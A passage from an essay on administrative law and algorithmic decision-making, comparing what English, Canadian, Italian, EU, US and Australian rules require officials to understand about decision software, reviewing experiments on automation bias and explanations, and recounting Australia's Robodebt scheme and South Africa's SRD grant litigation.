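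However, English courts enforce the duty to inquire leniently. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide how far to inquire. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. A claimant can't win just by showing that further inquiry would have been sensible.

Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, questions whether that standard is strict enough. As Huq reports, Craig argues for a more demanding duty when AI contributes significantly to a decision, or for closer review when AI endangers fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate because, if an authority relies substantially on a system's recommendation, information about the system may be so central that deciding without it is irrational.

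The two approaches would often lead to the same result, since an authority that never asked about error rates might well lose under either. They differ when an authority made only limited inquiries. Suppose a council buys a model whose vendor has tested it only in another city, where claimants are younger and move less often. The council could win under *Plantagenet Alliance*, because a reasonable council might accept the vendor's report. Under Craig's stricter review, the judge could examine more closely whether the report gave the council enough information about its own claimants. Huq's approach is practical because courts can use it now, but it depends on judges' willingness to call a limited inquiry irrational.

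Lord Sales would read the *Tameside* duty as including a reasonable examination of the risk of bias. He also suggests that when there are signs of a systemic problem, courts should require the authority to explain how the system works, because the authority has information that the claimant lacks.

### Bias and the vendor's word

*R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020) involved a stricter duty. Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged the force's use of live face recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist. The Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, and the Court of Appeal held that the police had not met this duty.

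The police pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The court replied that people also make mistakes recognizing faces, so the check didn't remove the need to consider bias in the software. The police had figures on wrong matches for men and women, but the system deleted the images of people it did not match. Nobody could calculate an error rate for either group without knowing how many men and women had passed the cameras.

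The supplier said it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnic groups but, for commercial reasons, would not release the details. The court found this understandable, but held that the police could not rely on it to discharge their own duty. They had never tried to establish, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias.

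The court required the force to investigate how reliable the software was for different groups. It did not find that the software was biased, and it did not expect officers to know how a neural network compares faces. Casale notes that the equality duty covers only characteristics the Act protects, such as race and sex. A model that works badly for people in poor neighborhoods might not breach it.

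The Supreme Court of Canada reached a similar result under a different law in *Ewert v Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected to five psychological and actuarial tools that the federal prison service used to assess inmates, including their risk of reoffending. Nobody had shown that the tools worked as well for Indigenous prisoners as for others, and the service had known of this concern since 2000. A statute required the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was as accurate as possible.

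The court held that the service had breached this duty by continuing to use the tools without investigating. Ewert did not have to prove that his scores were wrong, which would have been very difficult without the missing research. At a minimum, the service had to study whether the tools were less accurate for Indigenous prisoners. If they were, it might have to stop using them.

### Italy's more demanding standard

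Italian courts have gone further in a series of cases about teachers. Under a national recruitment plan, software assigned teachers to posts according to their merit ranking and preferences. Monterossi describes in *Algorithmic Decisions and Transparency* how the software gave some highly ranked teachers posts far from home, in subjects and school levels they had not requested, while lower-ranked colleagues got what they wanted.

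The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled in judgment 2270/2019 that authorities may use such software for standardized procedures, and should even be encouraged to. But it required that people be able to know the rule the software applies and that judges be able to review it fully. Nobody could understand how the software had assigned the posts, and the court held that this was enough to invalidate the procedure.

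Under Judgment 8472/2019, a decision also may not rest on the algorithm alone. The court described the official's task as checking the result and "validating or, on the contrary, refuting" it (quoted in Galetta and D'Ancona, *Italy*, 2026). To refute a posting, an official would need the case factors: the teacher's rank and preferences, the vacancies at the time, and the rule that decided between candidates. The authority must also disclose the source code and explain the software so that an ordinary citizen can follow it. Someone in the authority, or working for it, therefore has to understand the computation.

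This standard suits software that applies written rules, because an official can rework a result by hand, given time. Galetta and D'Ancona observe that machine-learning models raise different problems. If an official can't tell why a neural network preferred one applicant, the official has nothing specific to refute. A court could then hold the system unlawful, or it could accept a check that the result looks plausible. Accepting such a check would weaken the standard considerably.

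Law 132/2025, Italy's first law devoted to AI, partly codifies these rulings. Article 14 allows public authorities to use AI only to support their decisions, and a person remains solely responsible for the outcome (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). Authorities must let the people concerned know how the AI works, make its use traceable, and train their staff, all within existing budgets. The law doesn't specify how much the responsible person has to understand about the AI.

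Because the law borrows the EU's definition of AI, it probably doesn't cover rule-based software like the teachers' program, though the court's principles do. AI systems, however, may fall outside the stricter of those principles. Benelli (2025), in *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza*, quotes a Council of State ruling that distinguishes algorithmic decisions from algorithms that merely support a person. An authority could argue that the stricter principles apply only to algorithmic decisions, and Article 14 would class every AI system as support.

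French law also requires the authority to master its algorithm, but only for fully automated decisions. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini compares national laws and argues that authorities increasingly exercise discretion in advance, when they design the algorithm. If so, the people who commission an algorithm may need to understand it better than the caseworkers who use it.

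### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses understanding directly. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for faults and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
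- interpret the output correctly, for example with the help of available interpretation tools;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system safely.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's prompts instead of looking carefully for information oneself. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) traces the concept to research on cockpit crews.

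The European Commission's 2021 proposal required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. The final Act requires them to "properly understand" only the "relevant" ones. Neither version required them to know how the system computes its outputs. For example, an overseer can know that a model performs poorly for people with short work histories without knowing why.

The duty to interpret the output comes closest to requiring officials to know the case factors, but how much it requires depends largely on what the screen shows. If Eva's caseworker sees only the number 70, interpreting it correctly may just mean knowing that it isn't a 70% probability of fraud. An interpretation tool might show Eva's move and irregular income as factors, but Article 14 doesn't require every system to have such a tool.

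Article 14 requires providers to make it possible for overseers to understand the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article explicitly requires the overseer to understand the system before acting on its output, though someone who didn't understand it could hardly be called competent. Overseers also need authority, because a trainee who knows exactly where a model fails can't oversee it if only her manager may override the score.

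The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive the second verification in policing, migration, border control and asylum. These provisions are part of the rules for high-risk systems that begin to apply in December 2027.

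### Justifying a model by its results

The US law professor Cary Coglianese and the data scientist David Lehr argue in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) that American agencies can lawfully use models whose individual outputs nobody can explain. Iorio notes in *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures* (2026) that they distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which means showing the public what the government is doing, from "reasoned transparency", which means showing why. They think an agency can give reasons without describing how the model combined the facts of each case.

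The agency would state its goal for the model, including the outcome it trained the model to predict. It would validate the model by comparing its predictions with known outcomes in cases not used in training. It would also show that the model's results serve the goal, perhaps because inspectors find more violations with the same number of visits. In a particular person's case, it could confirm that the data were correct and the software ran as intended.

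American courts already review agency models in roughly this way. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a case about car safety rules, the Supreme Court required an agency to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made." The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, generally defers to an agency's model unless the model has no rational relationship to the reality it is supposed to represent.

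A rule can still fail this review. In 2007, the same appeals court struck down parts of a rule on truck drivers' working hours because the agency had not let the public comment on the method behind its model of driver fatigue and crash risk, and had not explained critical elements of that method.

Coglianese and Lehr's approach works well for choosing which restaurants to inspect, because an inspector then looks at the kitchen. It also makes the agency state what its algorithm should predict, and that choice is often the problem. Amsterdam, for example, would have had to defend training a model on what past investigators had found suspicious.

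It works less well when the output largely decides one person's case. The truck rule applied to a whole industry, whose members could hire experts and criticize the model before the rule took effect. A claimant usually encounters the model after it has scored her. The model's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it was right about her. Confirming that her data were correct would help, unless the model had treated a correct fact about her, such as a hospital stay, as a sign of fraud.

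### Speed cameras and breath analyzers

Police officers have long relied on machines they can't explain. An officer who uses a breath analyzer needs to know when to use it and how to take the sample, but not how it measures alcohol with infrared light. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, Pasquale (2025) accepts that a simple computer-generated description is enough to justify a ticket when a video shows the driver passing a red light. If these practices are acceptable, a caseworker might reasonably ask why she has to know more about a fraud-detection model.

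The officer doesn't need to know how the device works because other people have checked it. In Britain, the police can rely on a device's readings for a speeding or drink-driving charge only if the government has approved that type of device. Galetta and D'Ancona report that Italy's Court of Cassation ruled in 2023 that automatic traffic enforcement is lawful only with technically approved devices. Engineers can test a speed camera against a vehicle moving at a known speed, and a breath analyzer against a sample with a known amount of alcohol.

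Courts sometimes also examine how a device works. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the Supreme Court of New Jersey reviewed a breath analyzer whose source code had been studied by outside experts. It found the device reliable enough for use in court, subject to conditions, and ordered the correction of a programming error that could affect the result when a person gave a third sample. The arresting officers did not need to know any of this, but someone had to find the error before it could be corrected.

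Fraud and reoffending scores are harder to check than these measurements. A car has a speed when the camera records it, but no instrument can measure the true probability that Eva will commit fraud. A tester can only check whether people with similar scores committed fraud at the predicted rate, and that rate may change when the economy or the benefit rules change.

The law also defines speeding by a number, so an accurate reading settles the main issue. Scoring above 50 is not an offense, so an official who uses the score still has to connect it to a legal question, such as whether there are grounds to demand bank statements. The case factors can matter more to that question than the score.

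A suspect can often challenge a measurement with other evidence. Some speed cameras photograph a car twice as it crosses painted lines, so anyone can estimate its speed from the distance it travelled and the time between the photographs. A claimant has no comparable way to check an algorithm's estimate of her risk.

The comparison is stronger for some learned models. Testers can give a face-recognition system thousands of pairs of photographs, knowing which pairs show the same person, and measure how often it fails for each demographic group. A public body could approve such systems the way governments approve speed cameras. The police in *Bridges* had no independent testing of this kind, only the supplier's assurance. With good testing, an officer would need to know the conditions in which the system works, such as lighting and camera angle, and what to do with a doubtful match.

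### Signing reasons that software wrote

Generative AI raises a different problem, because it can supply the reasons along with the recommendation. Nevada's employment department planned to use a Google service to help the referees who rule on disputed unemployment claims. As Pasquale describes it, the software reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommends a result, and supplies an analysis. A referee reviews the recommendation and signs or revises it. The department hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

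An Australian case shows that much can depend on whether an official has thought about a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official entered information into a computer system that generated a standard letter to a taxpayer. According to the letter, the taxpayer could clear his debt by paying about 839,000 Australian dollars, apparently including interest. He paid, and the tax office then demanded more interest.

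Two of the three Federal Court judges ruled for the tax office, holding that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and that no official had actually decided to waive the remaining interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to adapt to automation. The ruling let the tax office disown its own letter, even though requiring a mental process might seem to protect people from thoughtless government. The court did not address how well an official must understand software. Several Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as an official's.

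Pasquale relies on another Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman* (1995). A minister had to consider representations about an Aboriginal site but read only a summary of important ones. The court held that he had to apply his own mind to what people had submitted. By this standard, a Nevada referee could not rely on the software's account of the evidence. The US Supreme Court expressed a similar idea in *Morgan v. United States* (1936), holding that "the one who decides must hear", although assistants may sift and analyze the evidence.

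Signing someone else's draft is not unlawful in itself, since judges sign opinions their clerks drafted. Pasquale rejects this comparison because a language model predicts words and has no experience of the world in which the dispute arose. That may matter when a case depends on whether a worker was right to fear her supervisor, but it seems less important when the issue is whether she filed her claim on time. The stronger objection is that the referee may never examine the evidence behind the draft.

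Suppose the employer says that a worker quit, and the worker says that her manager fired her. If the referee hears both, decides whom to believe, and then finds that the draft gives the same grounds, those grounds are the referee's own. The ruling explains the referee's decision, so it doesn't matter that software wrote the words, or even that the model's written reasons may not describe how it reached its recommendation.

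But if the referee signs because the software is usually right, the ruling states reasons that did not produce the decision, which is the same defect as in the false letter to Parent A. The signature would meet the formal requirement but not the duty to give the reasons for the decision.

A five-minute review makes this more likely, because an hour of testimony runs to roughly 9,000 words, which takes more than half an hour to read. A referee who conducted the hearing has already heard the evidence, but may still need time to compare it with the documents and the draft. Pasquale cites experts' concern that a reviewing court in Nevada cannot replace the referee's judgment with its own, so if a referee carelessly signs a draft containing an invented fact, the error could survive an appeal.

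The duty is also difficult to enforce. When *Morgan* returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the justices said that courts should not normally question officials about their mental processes. Pasquale discusses a proposal by the law professor Adam Samaha for "thoughtfulness audits" of decision-makers. Samaha warns that these audits would cost money and that rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify. English courts generally resist new reasons that an authority offers after someone challenges its decision. Lord Sales thinks courts should be especially careful when the responsible official can't personally explain why the system reached its result.

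Nevada could design the process to produce better evidence. The referee could record whom they believed on each disputed fact before seeing the software's draft. The system could then save the referee's notes, the draft and the signed ruling. If the draft contradicted the notes and the referee changed sides, the file would show that a person had reconsidered, or at least that the software had influenced the result. A reviewing judge could learn more from this record than from the signature.

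### What each rule requires

None of these rules requires the individual official to follow the computation. They are most similar on reliability, which the authority is often expected to investigate, and differ most on the case factors. In the table, "authority" means that the organization needs the knowledge but can obtain it from specialists.

| Legal source | Purpose and limits | Reliability | Case factors | Computation |
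|---|---|---|---|---|
| English rules on delegation | Authority must know what it is handing over | Only under Casale's proposal | No | No |
| English rules on discretion and relevant considerations | Yes, including what the model omits | Yes, in Sales's view | Sometimes | No |
| *Tameside*, as Huq reads it | Yes | Yes, more with heavier reliance | Depends on the decision | No |
| *Bridges* (equality duty) | Not at issue | Authority, for protected groups | No | No |
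| *Ewert* | Not at issue | Authority, for Indigenous prisoners | No | No |
| Italian Council of State | Yes | Authority, through continued testing | Yes, to validate or refute a result | Authority |
| Italy's Law 132/2025 | Probably | Not specified | Not specified | Authority must make the AI's working knowable |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes, as part of capacities and limitations | Only as far as needed to interpret the output | No |
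| US review of agency models | Authority | Authority | Not usually for general rules | Authority must explain its method and assumptions |
| Approved measuring devices | Yes, for correct use | Approving body | The reading itself is usually enough | Approving body, where needed |
| *Pintarich* and *Tickner* | No rule about software; an official must think about the matter | No | Official must know the submissions in *Tickner* | No |

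## Do explanations help people catch wrong decisions?

Rules that require explanations assume that somebody will use them. An official who sees why a model flagged Eva should notice the clerical error about her move, and a claimant who reads why she lost her benefit should be able to tell whether to appeal. Researchers have run many experiments on people who receive advice from software, with mostly disappointing results. They have done much less research on the people affected by the decisions, but benefit programs in Australia and South Africa show how errors can persist when claimants get little useful information.

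### Clear models and large mistakes

Rudin argued that officials can use a model more sensibly if they can see how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested a version of this idea in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but its predictions were almost always the same, so the main difference was what people saw.

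The simplest formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw it were better at guessing its predictions. They were no more likely to follow those predictions for ordinary apartments, although most would have made better estimates by doing so.

The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made the prediction far too high. People who saw a formula could in principle have spotted the problem, but in the first two experiments they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't see one.

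Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw a formula no longer did worse. In the fourth, some participants got a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates, and seeing the formula then made no significant difference.

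The participants were laypeople paid a few dollars, and a caseworker who used the same model every day would get to know it better. The formula also helped the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment by looking for a case the model would get wrong. An auditor could look for such cases in an interpretable model before an agency starts using it, even if the formula doesn't help a busy official with a single file.

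### When an explanation makes bad advice more convincing

Many early studies found that explaining an AI's individual recommendations improved people's decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with AI help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that persuaded people to follow the AI would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood it.

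Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people and, after screening, had about 100 in each version of each task. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that most influenced the AI.

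On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence did better than either, at 89%. Adding an explanation did not change this significantly (88%). On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognize these mistakes without help, and may have learned to rely on the AI less.

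An explanation can thus improve an agency's average while making things worse for the people the model gets wrong. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 claims. Without explanations, officials accept 80% of its correct recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% and 70%. If rejecting a correct recommendation always leads to a wrong decision, and rejecting a wrong one to a correct decision, the results of this invented example are:

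| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 72 | 81 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 5 | 3 |
| Correct decisions in total | 77 | 84 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 5 | 7 |

The agency could report seven more correct decisions, but two more people would suffer from a model error that an official could have caught.

How much an explanation helps also depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two earlier experiments and finds large differences between them. In one, participants detected deceptive texts better with any of three aids, including one that highlighted words at random. Random highlighting can't show how a model works, so better performance doesn't prove that people understood the model. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply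 what they are missing.

### Officials and real cases

Officials have training and responsibilities that online participants lack, so they might respond differently. The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

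In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. In the second, with 904, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, it didn't matter whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

The stereotyping pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which was recent at the time, had made officials more alert to discrimination. The experiments therefore show that people can follow advice selectively, but not that Dutch officials do. If an official already has a very negative view of a group, a plausible explanation may only confirm it.

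Real decisions in Allegheny County provide more encouraging evidence. After the county introduced its screening tool in 2016, a technical fault gave the model some wrong inputs, often zeros where a family had a history with the authorities, so call screeners saw some incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions, using data on 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017.

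When a referral showed a score between 11 and 15, screeners sent it for investigation almost 60% of the time if the score should have been higher, and around 30% of the time otherwise. These choices appear to have been good. After visiting the families, investigators opened a case for more than half of the referrals whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Screeners were less successful at catching scores that were too high. When the tool made investigation the default, staff investigated 66% of referrals. They investigated 57% when the family should not have been in that category. The difference is modest, although what the caller said may have justified some of these investigations.

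The screeners did this without any explanation of the score. They had heard the call, they could look up the family's correct history in the county's records, and many had made such decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing the model's inputs might have exposed the fault. But it might also have discouraged screeners from opening the original records, and they could then have missed more errors.

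The study was not an experiment, so it can't separate these possible causes. It also can't show that the screeners recognized a score as wrong, because they may have decided mainly from the call and the records.

Newer research also includes professionals. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which child-protection workers used an algorithm's predictions effectively. The workers knew what information the algorithm used, and they had an advantage over it because they could also consider other information. The trial tested access to predictions, not explanations, so it is stronger evidence for giving officials a clear list of inputs than for explaining each score.

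Results for judges are mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges in one trial followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. In another study, of only 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, perhaps because they were good at picking out relevant information it lacked. But judges who override an algorithm do not always correct a mistake. The review also describes sentencing research in which a defendant's race helped predict when judges departed from the algorithm's advice, with Black defendants receiving longer sentences.

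### What helps people notice an error

People seem to catch errors most often when they have good information that the software did not use or got wrong. The Allegheny screeners, for example, had the call and the original records. Vaccaro and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in a 2024 review of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, but the combination tended to do better when people alone were more accurate than the AI. But extra information helps only if people notice it. Participants who used the two-fact apartment model could see the number of bedrooms, which the model ignored, yet its inflated prediction still raised their estimates.

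The order in which officials see information may matter too. In the apartment experiments, people who saw a formula did as well as everyone else when they made their own estimates first. An agency could have a caseworker read Eva's file and record a view before the score appears. This would take longer than checking the score alone, and a caseworker with five minutes per file might write down a guess.

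Software can also show officials when to be careful, instead of explaining its recommendation. The warning about unusual apartments and the confidence figures in Bansal and colleagues' experiments both did this. Eva's caseworker could get a similar warning that few past claimants had Eva's combination of circumstances, or that the address records don't match.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tests whether information about an AI's bias makes people's parole decisions fairer. Participants first decided cases alone, then with either an AI recommendation to grant or deny parole or a recommendation plus an account of how biased it was. Their decisions were fairer when they had the bias information. However, the researchers produced that information with a random number generator instead of measuring bias in a real model. The result suggests that people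 can use such information, but an agency would still have to produce accurate figures for the case an official is deciding.

A more general reason for caution is that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, and researchers have only begun to examine how people oversee AI at work (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Participants in an experiment usually find out quickly whether they were right, but a caseworker who wrongly stops a benefit may never find out, and so has little chance to learn when the model fails.

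### Ben Green's criticism of oversight rules

In 2022, the technology policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require that officials be able to override the software or have meaningful input. Green argued that a law that relies on officials to catch errors has a serious problem if they often miss them.

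Green argues first that the evidence does not support the policies, because people are generally unable to do the required oversight. He also argues that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe. A vendor can sell a tool that makes many mistakes by pointing out that an official has the final say. The agency can then blame that official when something goes wrong, even though managers chose the tool and set the workload.

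He does not propose removing the officials. He wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review this evidence through a democratic process before the agency may go ahead.

The Allegheny study partly answers the first objection. Experienced staff with their own sources of information made better decisions than the faulty scores alone would have produced. But the county had not tested whether its staff could do this, and a different office might have had worse records or less time. The study shows that oversight can work, which is compatible with Green's demand that an agency prove its own oversight works.

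The test he proposes could be difficult to run. The workshop instructions in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) told participants that if organizations use only AI that is very good at its task, the remaining errors are hard for people to detect. Those errors are also rare. If a model is wrong in one case in 100, a caseworker who reviews 200 files will encounter about two errors, which is too few to measure how well she catches them. An agency could plant more errors, but a caseworker who expects them may be more careful than usual.

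A law can also avoid putting all the responsibility on the official. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act makes the provider and deployer share responsibility for effective oversight. This partly answers Green's concern about blame, though it also lets the two organizations blame each other.

People may want an official involved for reasons other than accuracy. A claimant can tell an official something that no database contains, and an official can show leniency where the law allows it. Green's criticism is weaker against a rule that requires human oversight for these reasons. But a government that defends oversight this way should not also cite it as proof that someone will notice the model's mistakes.

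### Robodebt and the missing step

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic rather than a complicated model to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The software compared the income recipients had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply details for each fortnight, the software divided the income in the tax records evenly over the period.

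Suppose a woman earned 20,800 Australian dollars over 13 fortnights, then lost her job and earned nothing for the next 13. She claimed benefits only while she was out of work. The software would divide 20,800 by 26 and treat her as having earned 800 dollars in every fortnight, including those when she had no job.

In a simplified, invented benefit rule, the full benefit is 550 dollars a fortnight. A recipient can earn 150 dollars without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. An income of 800 dollars therefore reduces the benefit by (800 − 150) × 0.5 = 325 dollars.

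| | While working (13 fortnights) | While out of work (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | 1,600 | 0 |
| Income after averaging | 800 | 800 |
| Benefit she received | 0 | 550 |
| Benefit due on her actual income | 0 | 550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | Not counted, as she made no claim | 225 |
| False overpayment per fortnight | 0 | 325 |

The government would demand $4,225 (13 × $325) from someone who owed nothing. Averaging would have given the right answer for a person who earned the same wage every fortnight. It was most likely to go wrong for people with casual or seasonal work, who are also more likely than others to need benefits for part of the year.

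The formula is a single division that most adults could follow, but it was an unlawful way to establish a debt. The law based benefits on a person's income in each fortnight, and an annual total cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The government demanded money without evidence that people owed it, and left them to prove that they did not.

In its early letters, the government told recipients about a difference between two income figures and asked them to check their details online, but did not clearly explain that the software would spread their income evenly if they didn't do so. A line reading "we have assumed that you earned 800 dollars in each fortnight from January to June" would have shown the woman in the example exactly what was wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the government, criticized the letters in 2017 for being unclear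 and omitting the number of a special helpline.

A recipient who spotted the error might still have struggled to prove it. Some of the supposed debts were years old, and she would have needed payslips or bank statements from jobs she had left long ago. Previously, compliance officers had often contacted employers to find out when people worked. The automated scheme removed most of that checking, so officials usually didn't look at the file, where they might have noticed six months without wages.

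Government lawyers were in a better position to notice. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way was not consistent with the law. A royal commission found in 2023 that the government had gone ahead anyway.

The Ombudsman's 2017 report recommended clearer letters and better help for recipients, but accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. Following those recommendations would have helped some people correct their records, but would not have made the averaging lawful. Ministers could also cite the report in the scheme's defense.

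A tribunal member, Terry Carney, identified the legal error in 2017 and set aside debts that depended on averaging. But the government did not appeal, so no court considered the question. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not easily learn that somebody with the same kind of debt had won.

In November 2019, the government finally conceded in the Federal Court that it had not validly established a debt against a woman named Deanna Amato. It announced in May 2020 that it would refund 721 million Australian dollars on 470,000 debts.

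### South Africa's relief grant

An applicant for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant may know why the software refused her and still be unable to correct the decision. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for people with almost no income. It pays 370 rand a month, about 23 US dollars.

Regulations from April 2022 allowed people to apply for the social grant only online. Software then checks each applicant against government databases and bank accounts, according to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (allAfrica, 2026). In many cases the regulations treated the result as final. *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (Wits University, 2026) gives the income limit as 624 rand.

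Suppose an applicant's brother sends her 700 rand to repay a loan. A check that counts money entering her account would put her over the income limit. A message saying that the software had found another source of income would accurately explain the refusal, and if it gave the amount, she might be able to tell which deposit to look at. But she would also need a person, or at least a form, to accept evidence that the money was not income.

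Gaffley reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022 and blames the new application process. The regulations had also tightened the income limit, so the fall does not measure how many people the software wrongly refused. Gaffley works for the Global Center on AI Governance, which has joined the case as a friend of the court, so he is not neutral.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations. On January 23, 2025, the High Court in Pretoria declared several of them unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorized the automated bank and database checks. It found that the system unfairly excluded eligible people. *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the judge, Leonard Twala, also saw an ulterior purpose in the government's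 design of the system.

The court ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income limit in line with the cost of living, and progressively increase the grant. These orders went well beyond transparency. Publishing the software's rules would not have helped an applicant without a phone, and a better refusal message would not have raised an income limit that was too low.

The government appealed. At the Supreme Court of Appeal hearing on August 25, 2026, the groups that had brought the case said that the databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time and that 99% of appeals against refusals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). These are one side's figures. If about a third of refusals were wrong, an appeal process in which only one in 100 appeals succeeded was probably failing to find the errors. Without that error rate, the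 high failure rate could simply mean that most people who appealed were ineligible.

The government told the court that expanding the SRD grant as ordered could cost up to 139 billion rand a year. Damons (2026) reports in *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* that the judges asked whether the online system excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills, and whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough.

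The court had not ruled by November 25, 2026. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that about 8 million people now receive the grant, and that the government is waiting for the ruling before completing plans for a permanent replacement. An appeal in South Africa normally suspends the order under appeal, so applicants may not yet have benefited from the High Court's ruling.

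### Trust and appeals

Governments often hope that explanations will make people trust their decisions. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested this in 2023 with two imaginary decisions, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. He varied whether participants learned that the algorithm was open to inspection and whether they received an explanation of the decision.

Explanations increased trust more than access did. They raised trust in the algorithm and, to some extent, in the official. But the effects differed between the visa and fraud cases, so an agency can't assume that the same explanation will work everywhere.

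In another experiment from 2023, Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people about imaginary loan decisions. Explanations made participants feel better informed, while a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no such effect from telling people that a human oversaw the algorithm. Participants apparently cared more about being able to contest the decision than about human oversight.

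Higher trust is not always a good result. In a 2019 experiment with a meal recommender, Eiband and colleagues found that explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones. A government could therefore gain trust with a letter that explains nothing. If Robodebt's letters had been friendlier and more confident, more people might have paid debts they did not owe.

A better measure than the number of appeals is whether an explanation leads people who were wrongly refused to appeal. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. After a vague letter, 100 people appeal, 20 of whom were wrongly refused. After a letter that states the income figure the agency used and where it came from, 100 people also appeal, but 80 of them were wrongly refused. The agency could then correct four times as many mistakes from the same number of appeals.

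Researchers could test whether explanations help people catch wrong decisions by randomly assigning claimants different refusal letters and having independent reviewers check a sample of the refusals. The sample would have to include claimants who did not appeal, so that researchers could estimate how many of them had been wrongly refused. Experiments such as those by Grimmelikhuijsen and by Yurrita and colleagues measure opinions about imaginary decisions, so they are weak evidence of how people would respond to a real refusal with a deadline for appeal.

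### Does explaining one case distract from the whole system?

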